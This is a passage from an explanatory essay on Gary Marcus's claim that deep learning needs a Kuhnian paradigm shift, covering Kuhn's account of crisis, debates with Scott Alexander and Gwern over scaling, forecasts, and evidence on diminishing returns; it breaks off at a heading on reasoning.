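# Gary Marcus's case that deep learning faces a Kuhnian crisis

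## Kuhn's theory of crisis and Marcus's argument about language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist formerly at New York University, has criticised deep learning since its revival in 2012. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. Most of the best-known AI systems of the past decade use it, including the models behind chatbots. Marcus argues that enlarging these networks will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. He attributes the models' false statements and reasoning errors to how they work, and he thinks the field needs a paradigm shift, probably to systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

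The term "paradigm shift" comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn's theory of when such shifts happen sets a stricter standard than everyday use of the phrase suggests. By that standard, Marcus's case depends on whether the failures he points to have persisted despite researchers' attempts to fix them by scaling up existing methods, and on whether those researchers have a rival approach to move to.

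### Normal science, anomaly and crisis

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science spends most of its time in what he called normal science. Scientists in the field share a paradigm, meaning the achievements, methods and standards that guide their research, and they work to extend it. Kuhn compared the problems they take on to puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that someone doing a crossword expects to have a reasonable chance of finishing it and expects success to depend mainly on their own ability. Failure to solve a puzzle in normal science likewise counts somewhat against the scientist but not against the paradigm.

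Kuhn used the word "anomaly" for a result that conflicts with what the paradigm leads researchers to expect. He argued from the history of science that every paradigm has anomalies and that most of them cause no crisis. The philosopher Karl Popper, by contrast, had held that a single reproducible anomaly should be enough to refute a theory. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory yielded only half of the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. Astronomers also tolerated a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury. Newton's theory could not explain it and general relativity later did, but Kuhn says it played no part in creating the crisis that led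 to relativity.

Kuhn doubted that any general rule determines which anomalies lead to a crisis. His examples suggest some circumstances that make one more likely, and usually several of them combine. The anomaly may contradict a basic generalisation of the paradigm, as the failure to detect motion through the ether did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory. It may prevent an application that people badly want, such as a working calendar in Copernicus's time. Or able people may have worked on it for a long time without success.

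When a field comes to see such an anomaly as more than a puzzle, it enters a crisis, a widespread loss of confidence in the paradigm. More and more leading scientists work on the problem. They propose different patches, none of which wins general acceptance, until practitioners no longer agree on what the paradigm is. By the early 1770s, for example, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory of combustion as there were chemists studying gases. Ptolemaic astronomers could always remove a given discrepancy by adjusting their system of circles, but the system's complexity grew far faster than its accuracy, and an error corrected in one place was likely to show up in another.

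Kuhn thought that all crises end in one of three ways. Normal science may solve the problem after all, or scientists may set it aside for a later generation with better tools. Otherwise, a new candidate for paradigm appears and scientists argue over whether to accept it. If it replaces the old paradigm, Kuhn calls the change a revolution.

Kuhn held that even a severe crisis cannot produce a scientific revolution without a candidate to replace the current paradigm. Anomalies may lead scientists to lose faith in a paradigm and look for alternatives, but they reject it only when they accept another, after comparing both with nature and with each other. In his view, someone who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has left science, and colleagues will see them as "the carpenter who blames his tools". Even a critic who is right may fail to persuade other scientists. Leibniz attacked Newton's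 idea of absolute space on purely logical grounds and never connected his objection to a problem in applying the theory. Physicists returned to it only in the late nineteenth century, when they faced such a problem.

A result alone does not determine whether it is a puzzle to solve within the paradigm or evidence against it. Copernicus saw evidence against Ptolemy where most of Ptolemy's other successors saw unfinished work. Much of the dispute about language models is likewise over how to interpret the same results.

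### Language models, scaling and symbols

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reason. Marcus built much of his case on two early LLMs from OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which continued whatever text a user typed. A hallucination is a false statement that an LLM presents as fact.

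The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) will take existing methods to general intelligence. Its main support came from scaling laws, such as those Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. In these fitted formulas, a model's error at predicting text falls steadily as its size, data and computing power grow. The formulas cover only prediction error, so the hypothesis also depends on the assumption that the abilities people care about will come with better prediction.

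Symbol manipulation is computation by explicit rules over discrete symbols, as in logic or ordinary program code. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus explains it with school algebra. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a machine substitutes 12 for y and gets 14. The rule works for any value of y, including values the machine has never encountered. Early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hoped to build intelligence this way, but purely symbolic systems did badly at recognising images and speech, where neural networks later did very well. Neurosymbolic AI combines symbol manipulation with neural networks, though researchers disagree about how closely a system must join them.

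In Kuhn's terms, scaling is the normal science of LLM research, and hallucinations are puzzles that researchers expect later models to solve. Marcus takes hallucinations as evidence that researchers are using the wrong kind of model.

### The argument from 2018 to 2022

Put together from several papers and essays, his argument runs as follows:

1. The scaling hypothesis has had an exceptionally well-funded trial.
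2. Each generation of models makes the same kinds of mistake.
3. The mistakes have a common cause, which is that the models lack reliable internal models of the world and the means to manipulate symbols.
4. The field should therefore put serious money and effort into other approaches.

Marcus developed the idea of a common cause before LLMs became famous. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) lists ten problems with deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its difficulty in telling causes from correlations. He treats many of them as extensions of one fundamental problem, which is that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but break down on more distant ones.

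Marcus's simplest illustration is his own 1997 experiment. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, writing the numbers in binary and using only even numbers as training examples. The networks learned those examples and got some other even numbers right, but they failed on odd numbers. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network would output 14, or 1110. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the network had learned to put a 0 there whatever the input. A person who notices that all the other output digits match the input will copy the last digit too. Adding more units or layers did not help.

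Those networks were tiny, and the step from them to an LLM is an argument by analogy. Marcus defended it by saying that modern networks learn by the same procedure, depend just as much on their training data, and fail in similar ways. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, the mean accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. A network that had learned the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. The same paper also mentions widening the range of training examples as a way around the limit, but Marcus thought this more useful for images than for language. In hindsight this looks like the weakest point of the analogy, since scaling up LLMs amounts to widening the range of language examples.

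Marcus discussed GPT-2's errors in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Told that somebody had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes at "my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it counted seventeen instead of seven. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus argued that GPT-2 kept no record of the situation it was describing. A video game, by contrast, stores where a character is and what the character carries, and updates this record after every move. Linguists suppose that readers do something similar as they follow a story. Marcus wrote that unless AI systems represent the world in this structured way and reason over those representations, they will "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding what is going on.

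The diagnosis fits his examples, but so do others. Judging by output alone, a model with no record of where the clothes are is hard to distinguish from one with a poor record, which more training might improve. Marcus had a more general reason for his diagnosis. In *Not on the Best Path*, a later interview with Leah Hoffmann for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, he distinguished approximating a function from learning it. A list of even numbers, however long, is different from the concept "even number", and in his view neural networks work with the list.

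By the time of the Nautilus essay, GPT-3 had replaced GPT-2, and Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had tested it for the same weaknesses. They wrote a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. A later OpenAI system, intended to reduce such nonsense, generated an explanation that eating a sock helps the brain come out of meditation.

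*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Marcus as granting that GPT-3 was "genuinely better than GPT-2" and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But Marcus saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had changed. Because his claim is about kinds of error, a new model that corrects last year's examples does not refute it. This makes the claim more robust but also harder to test, because a determined critic can usually find new examples.

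The Nautilus essay also makes arguments against scaling that do not rely on examples of models' mistakes. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which Marcus denied amounts to comprehension. He compared them to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in chip production, because both are observed regularities that can stop. He thought a point of diminishing returns might already be near, and cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures. A Google paper had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

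Marcus makes the point about money most clearly in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a June 2022 blog post replying to Alexander. He wrote that the field had given the scaling hypothesis "a really good look", on a larger budget than all but a handful of projects in history. Alexander had described him as saying that GPT's failures prove statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus objected that he had never claimed this, and that the failures were "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. The budget matters because failure after a small effort would be weak evidence against the method. This is also the part of the argument closest to Kuhn, who thought that long, unsuccessful work by able people was one of the things that turn a puzzle into a source of crisis.

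Marcus has never proposed abandoning deep learning. In 2018 he called it a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and he most feared that the field would get stuck improving one accessible but limited class of models. In his Nautilus essay, he argues for combining deep learning with symbolic AI because much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and making a network relearn all of it from raw data is wasteful. He adds that symbolic programs do arithmetic more reliably and are easier to verify formally and to inspect.

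Marcus could also point to some successes for symbolic methods. At the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1 in a competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. These examples show that symbols can help in games with fixed rules. They are much weaker evidence that symbols can help with everyday language and common sense, where Marcus finds fault with LLMs and where older symbolic programs had never done well.

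### His odds and what would change his mind

In the June 2022 post, Marcus also put the probability that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the probability that it will need symbol manipulation as part of the mix at 80%. Alexander had put them at 60% and 34%. Marcus's figures leave about ten percentage points for a shift without symbol manipulation. He gave odds of less than 20% that scaling and the three standard network designs (convolutional, recurrent and transformer) would by themselves reach AGI and reliable reasoning. He added that he could be right about the need for a shift and "wrong about what that paradigm shift turns out to be". This concession weakens his case for neurosymbolic AI but not his case against pure scaling.

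The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked for tasks at which even a GPT-10 would do poorly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if GPT-10 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and tell us when to laugh. He had proposed a similar comprehension challenge in 2014, and in the interview with Hoffmann he asked for films outside the training data. The promise applies only if GPT-10 is GPT-3 made bigger, with "no extra bells and whistles", so if a model passed with the help of a search engine, a separate memory or other added programs, Marcus could reply that the additions were the new idea.

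Much depends on what counts as a new idea, which Marcus called the hard part. The best treatment he knew was a short tweet describing the current regime, by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, a language-processing researcher at Edinburgh. Marcus's working definition of a paradigm shift was anything outside the regime the tweet described. For example, he considered GPT-3 part of the old paradigm because it was "pretty much just GPT-2 but bigger". He would call it a paradigm shift if the field turned to using LLMs as one component of a larger architecture, with a discrete memory in which the system could write and read symbolic propositions.

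Many things could meet a definition this broad. One reader asked under the post whether a transformer with an external memory, which researchers had already built, counted as a shift. People can now ask the same about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Marcus complained in the same post that some of Alexander's terms were just as loose. For example, a "deep learning based model" could be a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen. If the first AGI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic system, he expected GPT's supporters to declare victory, and he would claim a moral victory himself.

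### How far the Kuhnian label is his own

Marcus uses Kuhn's vocabulary sparingly. In 2020 he called deep learning a "data-driven paradigm", and in a Carnegie Council interview in November 2021, his host credited him with calling for a "new AI paradigm". In June 2022 he wrote "Thank Kuhn" that Alexander had been brave enough to bring up paradigm shifts, since they were what the whole discussion was really about. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), a review of the Nautilus essay, he wrote that he still thought a paradigm shift was necessary.

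Neither the 2018 paper nor the Nautilus essay mentions Kuhn, and Marcus is not known to have used "anomalies" or "crisis" in Kuhn's sense. He remarked in 2020 that GPT-2 was typical of its time "rather than being anomalous", but there the word has its everyday meaning. The full Kuhnian account, in which hallucinations are anomalies that push the scaling programme into crisis, is therefore a reconstruction of his argument.

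The reconstruction fits some of what Marcus says better than the rest. He often cites eminent doubters, as one would expect in a crisis. In 2018 he cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had called himself "deeply suspicious" of its central training procedure. In 2022 he cited Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who agreed that scale alone would probably not be enough. He also cited the paper on BIG-bench, a large collaborative test of language models, which concluded that some abilities would need new approaches. But in the Nautilus essay he complains that almost all research investment had moved towards deep learning, and a field that invests like that has not lost confidence in its paradigm. So by Marcus's own account, AI in 2022 had prominent dissenters but was not in a general crisis.

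Kuhn's requirement of a rival paradigm is even harder to meet. A new paradigm must solve most of the problems that defeated the old one while keeping much of its ability to solve other problems. In 2022 no neurosymbolic system could write and converse across as many subjects as GPT-3 while avoiding its mistakes. Kuhn's theory can also support a quite different history of AI. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar (2023) describes how methods that learn from data replaced hand-written expert systems, which had run into the difficulty of extracting knowledge from experts. In his account, the newest paradigm is large pre-trained models, including GPT-3.

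## Replies from defenders of scaling, and doubts about the use of Kuhn

Marcus's argument works only if the failures of one generation of models are evidence about the next. Scott Alexander denied that they are. His June 2022 reply, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, grew out of a smaller dispute about DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He had predicted that updates would soon fix many of its flaws, and pointed out that later GPT models no longer made most of the errors on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis, given a day with the upcoming GPT-4, would still find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

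### Alexander's reply of 2022

Alexander based his argument on the models' size relative to the brain. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. For the brain he used a figure of 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible" answer because brains do not map neatly onto neural networks and nobody knows how to do the calculation. By these figures, GPT-2 was a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was a thousandth the size and could reason noticeably better. Alexander could not see how Marcus concluded from this progression that the approach was a dead end. If GPT-2 scored 20% on an ideal test of every reasoning problem and GPT-3 scored 40%, he argued, some later GPT might score 100%, and Marcus had not named any kind of problem that such a model could never solve.

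Alexander did not rule out that a series rising from 20 to 40 could level off at 60, but he thought the results so far favoured scaling. Marcus answered with BIG-bench, on which some scores had risen with model size and others had not, a difference that a single overall score would hide. He also complained that he had never claimed proof. Alexander seems to have changed his wording in response, because his post now has "provide evidence" and "shown" where Marcus quoted "prove" and "proven". They still disagree, since Alexander thought the failures were hardly even evidence.

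As Alexander understood Marcus, a system that could model the world would never make such ridiculous mistakes. Alexander thought people have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that at their best approximate a formal model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He noted that she was not missing any part of her brain and was doing what adults do, only worse. He also cited the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

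From such cases Alexander concluded that logic develops out of weaker abilities, and he guessed that the underlying ability is predictive pattern-matching. On this view a brain or a network learns to predict simple patterns, then patterns among those patterns, until some of the higher layers behave like formal reasoning. He gave two biological reasons for this view. When one part of the brain dies, another can usually take over, which suggests that the parts have similar basic designs. And the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans gave evolution enough time to enlarge the brain, but probably not enough to produce a new architecture. He put his confidence in this account at close to 50–50.

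One child's score on one set of questions is limited evidence, but it does show that wrong answers alone are a poor reason to conclude that a system lacks a world model, unless Marcus is willing to say that the child lacks one too. Marcus replied in a footnote that human errors are irrelevant if AGI is meant to improve on people where they are weak, and that a machine that is bad at arithmetic should not count as AGI. This is a fair point about the standard for AGI, but it does not answer Alexander's objection to inferring a missing mechanism from a mistake.

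The psychologist Steven Pinker, with whom Marcus did his dissertation work, took Marcus's side in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…* He doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the last one's blunders, and thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also said that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. That was reasonable at the time, but it soon stopped being true of language models.

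Alexander also argued that language models might be powerful even if they never think as people do. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry. Deep Blue later beat a grandmaster but could not even play checkers. If narrow systems keep achieving more than anyone expects, Marcus could be right about AGI and the practical consequences might still be much the same as if he were wrong.

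### The five forecasts

Alexander ended his post with five forecasts.

| Forecast | Odds | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | As good as fulfilled |
| 2. Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps beats a ten-year-old | 66% | Open, though the ten-year-old has probably lost |
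| 3. The first system that most people agree is AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| 4. That system also involves no paradigm shift towards deliberately added neurosymbolic parts | 66% | Open; Marcus took the bet |
| 5. It involves no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and a longer attention window | 40% | Open; Marcus took the bet |

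Marcus immediately agreed with the first forecast and accepted the fourth and fifth as bets, though neither man named a stake. In early 2025, he came close to the admission that the first forecast requires. He conceded in *five ways in which the last 3 months* that his Nautilus essay had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

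The second has no agreed test. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind observes that models can solve research-level mathematics problems and still get trivial arithmetic wrong, citing a 2024 case in which a model gave 9.11 as greater than 9.9. A ten-year-old might well catch that error, but would now do worse than the models on most questions of the kind Marcus used to ask.

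The other three forecasts can't be tested until there is an AGI that most people recognise, and there isn't one. Even then, the fourth may be hard to settle. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus argues that AI companies have already quietly begun to use symbolic methods. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the neuro-symbolic approach a "broad church".

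Each of the last three forecasts contains the next, so together they divide Alexander's expectations into a 40% chance of no further shift, 26% of some other kind of shift, 24% of a neurosymbolic shift within the deep learning line, and 10% of an AGI that does not descend from that line. Marcus read the fourth forecast as leaving 34% for symbol manipulation. But that figure includes the last 10%, which might or might not involve symbols, so Alexander's odds for symbol manipulation were between 24% and 34%.

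### Gwern and Altman

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, defended scaling by pointing to the field's recent history. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that researchers had called GPT-3 a disappointment in 2020 and were calling its results obvious two years later, while "the curves have not bent". Gwern reread old papers and found many elaborate systems, some with a dozen hand-designed components, that larger standard models had since made pointless. Automated searches for better network designs had wasted computing power for the same reason. This directly answers Marcus's call to try other approaches, because researchers had tried many and scaling had outperformed them. However, most of those approaches were forms of deep learning, so this history is weaker evidence against hybrids with symbolic programs.

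Gwern also objected to the method of listing failures. Sampling a model's answers can show that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, since a better prompt may bring it out. For instance, getting existing models to write down their reasoning before answering had produced large gains. The principle is sound, but it lets a defender of scaling blame any failure on the prompt, which makes the defender's claim as hard to test as Marcus's.

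In later notes on the 2022 predictions, Gwern acknowledges several misses. Gwern had predicted that the big companies would remain too afraid of bad publicity to release their models, which ChatGPT soon disproved. Gwern had also expected scale to end image models' vulnerability to adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to fool them), but marked this "not yet proven" in 2025. Continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release, was supposed to come naturally with scale but was not yet in practical use.

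Another prediction was that parameter counts would stop rising, because DeepMind's Chinchilla study had found that existing models had too little training data for their size. If so, the distance to 100 trillion parameters was never a good measure of how far models had to go, and Alexander's comparison with the brain is much weaker. This does not much weaken the broader case for scaling, which also relies on data and computing power.

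Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept to one-liners. In April 2022, weeks after the Nautilus essay, he asked on Twitter for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", and in November 2024, amid press reports of slowing progress, he posted "there is no wall".

### How long a new paradigm might take

In May 2026 Alexander made a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. People often reason that language models can never be AGI, that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that AGI must then be far away. Alexander accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but disputes the third, because he thinks the wait depends on how large a shift AGI needs. He says critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. So he asks how long we should expect to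 wait for another advance as big as the transformer, or as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

He answers with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer an idea or technology has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. He gives the results without the working, which is short. Suppose that a paradigm reigns for T years in all and that we are looking at it at a random moment. Its present age is then a = uT, where u is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within the next t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that u must be at least a/(a + t). The probability of that is

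1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

This probability is one half when t = a and one quarter when t = a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for a successor is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of a successor within a little over five. Alexander remarks that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it will take about as long, three to five years.

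The result depends heavily on which advance one picks as the last paradigm. Alexander's own list of landmarks allows several other choices:

| Last paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
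| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The formula that gives a 25% chance of a new transformer by 2029 also gives a 25% chance that it will not come until after 2053, as the last column shows. Alexander has established his main point, that the need for a new paradigm does not guarantee a long delay, but he has not shown that a long delay is unlikely. The 2024 entry also casts doubt on his fifth forecast of 2022, because if reasoning at length was a paradigm shift, then an AGI that relies on it will have involved one.

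Lindy's Law assumes that we know nothing about how far the paradigm is through its life. Alexander thinks we do know something, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will soon add to their efforts, so he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound. But he also says that the leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If so, most of the extra researchers are not looking for one. He answers that proposals already exist, and that if scaling stalled, the companies would spend a few months trying them and then continue from where they had stopped. This may be right if somebody has already had the missing idea and it runs well on existing hardware. The formula also estimates when the next big advance will come, whatever it is, and that advance may not supply what AGI lacks.

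Commenters on Astral Codex Ten raised a concrete version of this worry. Some thought continual learning needs a different architecture from the start, so no amount of further training would turn a language model into a continual learner. Others replied that the obstacle was mostly practical, since a company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning.

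### Does Kuhn's theory fit a field of engineering?

Both sides in these exchanges assumed that AI has paradigms of the kind Kuhn described, an assumption people in the field were already debating in the 1980s. Partridge and Wilks (1986), in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, diagnosed a Kuhnian crisis in the AI of their day. AI researchers worked by running a program, seeing what went wrong and editing it, and they had begun to lose faith in this method under pressure from software engineers who wanted a full specification and a proof of correctness. But Partridge and Wilks did not think that contrary results had caused the crisis, or could have, and they took this as strong evidence that AI is engineering. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made the same point in a recent interview, saying "we're not doing science here. We're doing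 engineering."

Nguyen argues that deep learning has advanced by improving measured performance and has few theories that predict anything far from where researchers first tested them. If that is right, it is a problem for the Kuhnian reading of Marcus, because an anomaly in the strict sense contradicts a theory's predictions. A chatbot that invents a court case is a faulty product, but no theory of language models rules out such errors. Scaling laws are a partial exception to the lack of theory, since they hold over many orders of magnitude and let developers estimate a large model's prediction error before training it. A model that badly missed its predicted error would be a strict anomaly, whereas hallucinations count only against the looser assumption that other abilities will come with better prediction.

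But practical failures can also put pressure on a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, as problems with the calendar did in Copernicus's time. The bottlenecks in Dhar's history of AI suggest what an engineering equivalent of an anomaly might look like. Expert systems were held back by the slow work of getting rules out of experts. The machine learning that followed needed people to describe the data by hand, turning a scan into labels such as "inflammation", until deep learning could take in the raw image. Each method could no longer do what people needed, though no experiment had refuted a theory. Hallucination could be a similar bottleneck if long effort fails to remove it and it blocks uses that people care about.

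Dhar's case for calling pre-trained models a new paradigm rests on Kuhn's idea of exemplars, the model solutions that researchers imitate. He thinks the exemplar has changed from a network trained for one task to a pre-trained network that can be used for almost any task. William Benzon, an independent scholar, disagrees. In *Correcting Cowen's misleading presentation large language models* (2026), on his blog New Savanna, he says that GPT-3 crossed a threshold in performance but not in understanding, and that it introduced no fundamentally new ideas. He traces its statistical approach to language to work of the 1950s, such as J. R. Firth's remark that you know a word by the company it keeps. Dhar is looking for changes in what researchers build, while Benzon is looking for changes in what they understand. Marcus's view of GPT-3 is closer to Benzon's. The choice of starting date also affects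 the Lindy estimate, which gives a median wait of six years if the present paradigm began with GPT-3 in 2020 and about seventy if it began in the 1950s.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, may explain why the field rarely looks to be in crisis. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that a benchmark creates something like Kuhn's puzzle-solving, because people who disagree about theory can still compete for the same score. When models get close to the top score, researchers write a harder test, which can include failures that critics have found, and the competition continues.

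*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson, draws on interviews and a computational analysis of the field up to 2021. It describes how US government funders, tired of quarrelling schools and missed promises, pushed AI towards benchmarks from the late 1980s. Deep learning took over in the 2010s, which Koch and Peterson credit more to large datasets and fast chips than to any major intellectual advance. The result was an "epistemic monoculture" devoted to ever-larger models. Researchers win prestige with top scores, so the safest course is to improve a method that already works. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees at least some improvement, while nobody can plan when a breakthrough will happen.

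This supports Marcus's complaint that the field had become too narrow. It also weakens one inference from Kuhn, because neurosymbolic AI had received far less money and attention, so its lack of a rival to GPT-3 in 2022 was only weak evidence that no rival was possible. Gwern, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" that most deep learning researchers ignored or disliked. That description is consistent with a monoculture of deep learning but hard to reconcile with one of scaling.

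Koch and Peterson are also less critical of the field's narrowness than Marcus is. They credit the monoculture with unusually fast progress and with bringing the field closer to its original goal of general AI, after decades in which researchers explored freely and agreed on little. Their data end in 2021, about when the number of academic papers on neurosymbolic AI began to climb steeply, according to Scientific American.

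## Whether the failures have resisted scaling

Kuhn thought an unsolved problem becomes a source of crisis partly because able people fail to solve it for a long time. Three problems Marcus has written about could qualify: diminishing returns from scaling, errors in reasoning, and hallucination. Researchers have had more than four years since the Nautilus essay to work on them.

### Diminishing returns

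Diminishing returns are as old as the scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this formula for computing power:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here L is a model's average error at predicting the next token, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant. The formula applies when the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for a given C. If C grows tenfold, L changes by a factor of 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. A hundredfold increase cuts it by 21%. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times the computing power.

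Kaplan and colleagues found that this held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trend breaking at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the error reaches zero. Later versions of the formula, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), include a minimum error that more computing power cannot remove.

So the scaling law predicts slow improvement for a great deal of money. An anomaly would be a break in the curve, or further cuts in prediction error that no longer brought useful abilities. Much of Marcus's evidence from early 2025 shows neither. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) pointed to xAI's Grok 3, which had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still gave him an account of an earthquake in Montana that never happened. By the 2020 formula, 15 times the computing power cuts the error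 by about 13%. Grok's exponent may differ, but the formula gave no reason to expect a transformation.

The second kind of anomaly is harder to rule out, because prediction error is only loosely linked to ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which test scores are noisy and only weakly related to prediction error. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a closer link when the mix of training data stays the same. Under that condition, models with the same error have similar abilities regardless of size, although on some tasks scores do not improve as error falls.

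*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the most pessimistic estimate, that each tenfold increase in computing power now raises scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by only one or two percentage points. But the paper's fitted curve puts the largest models at about 90% and levels off near 95%. Models that close to the maximum have few points left to gain, so the flattening may have more to do with the test than with the models.

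Meanwhile, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers had put more of their effort into scaling reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned partly from a program that used fixed rules to verify some kinds of answer. Once trained, a model can use more computing power on each question by reasoning for longer before it answers.

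Marcus counted this as a vindication, since he had said that the field would need new techniques besides pure language models. He was right about that, because the companies would have had less reason to look for something else if bigger pre-training runs had been enough. But he also thought the new method was unlikely to work well outside mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would rescue the enterprise.

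Progress on well-defined tasks has since sped up, at least at one company. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic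 in October 2026* (2026).

Even the lowest of these estimates implies no slowdown. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI helping with the research. Marcus expected the returns to run out, and they have not, but defenders of pure scaling cannot credit the speed-up to scale alone. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions, which is that the diminishing returns are real but the field has kept offsetting them by getting more out of each unit of computing power.

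### Reasoning

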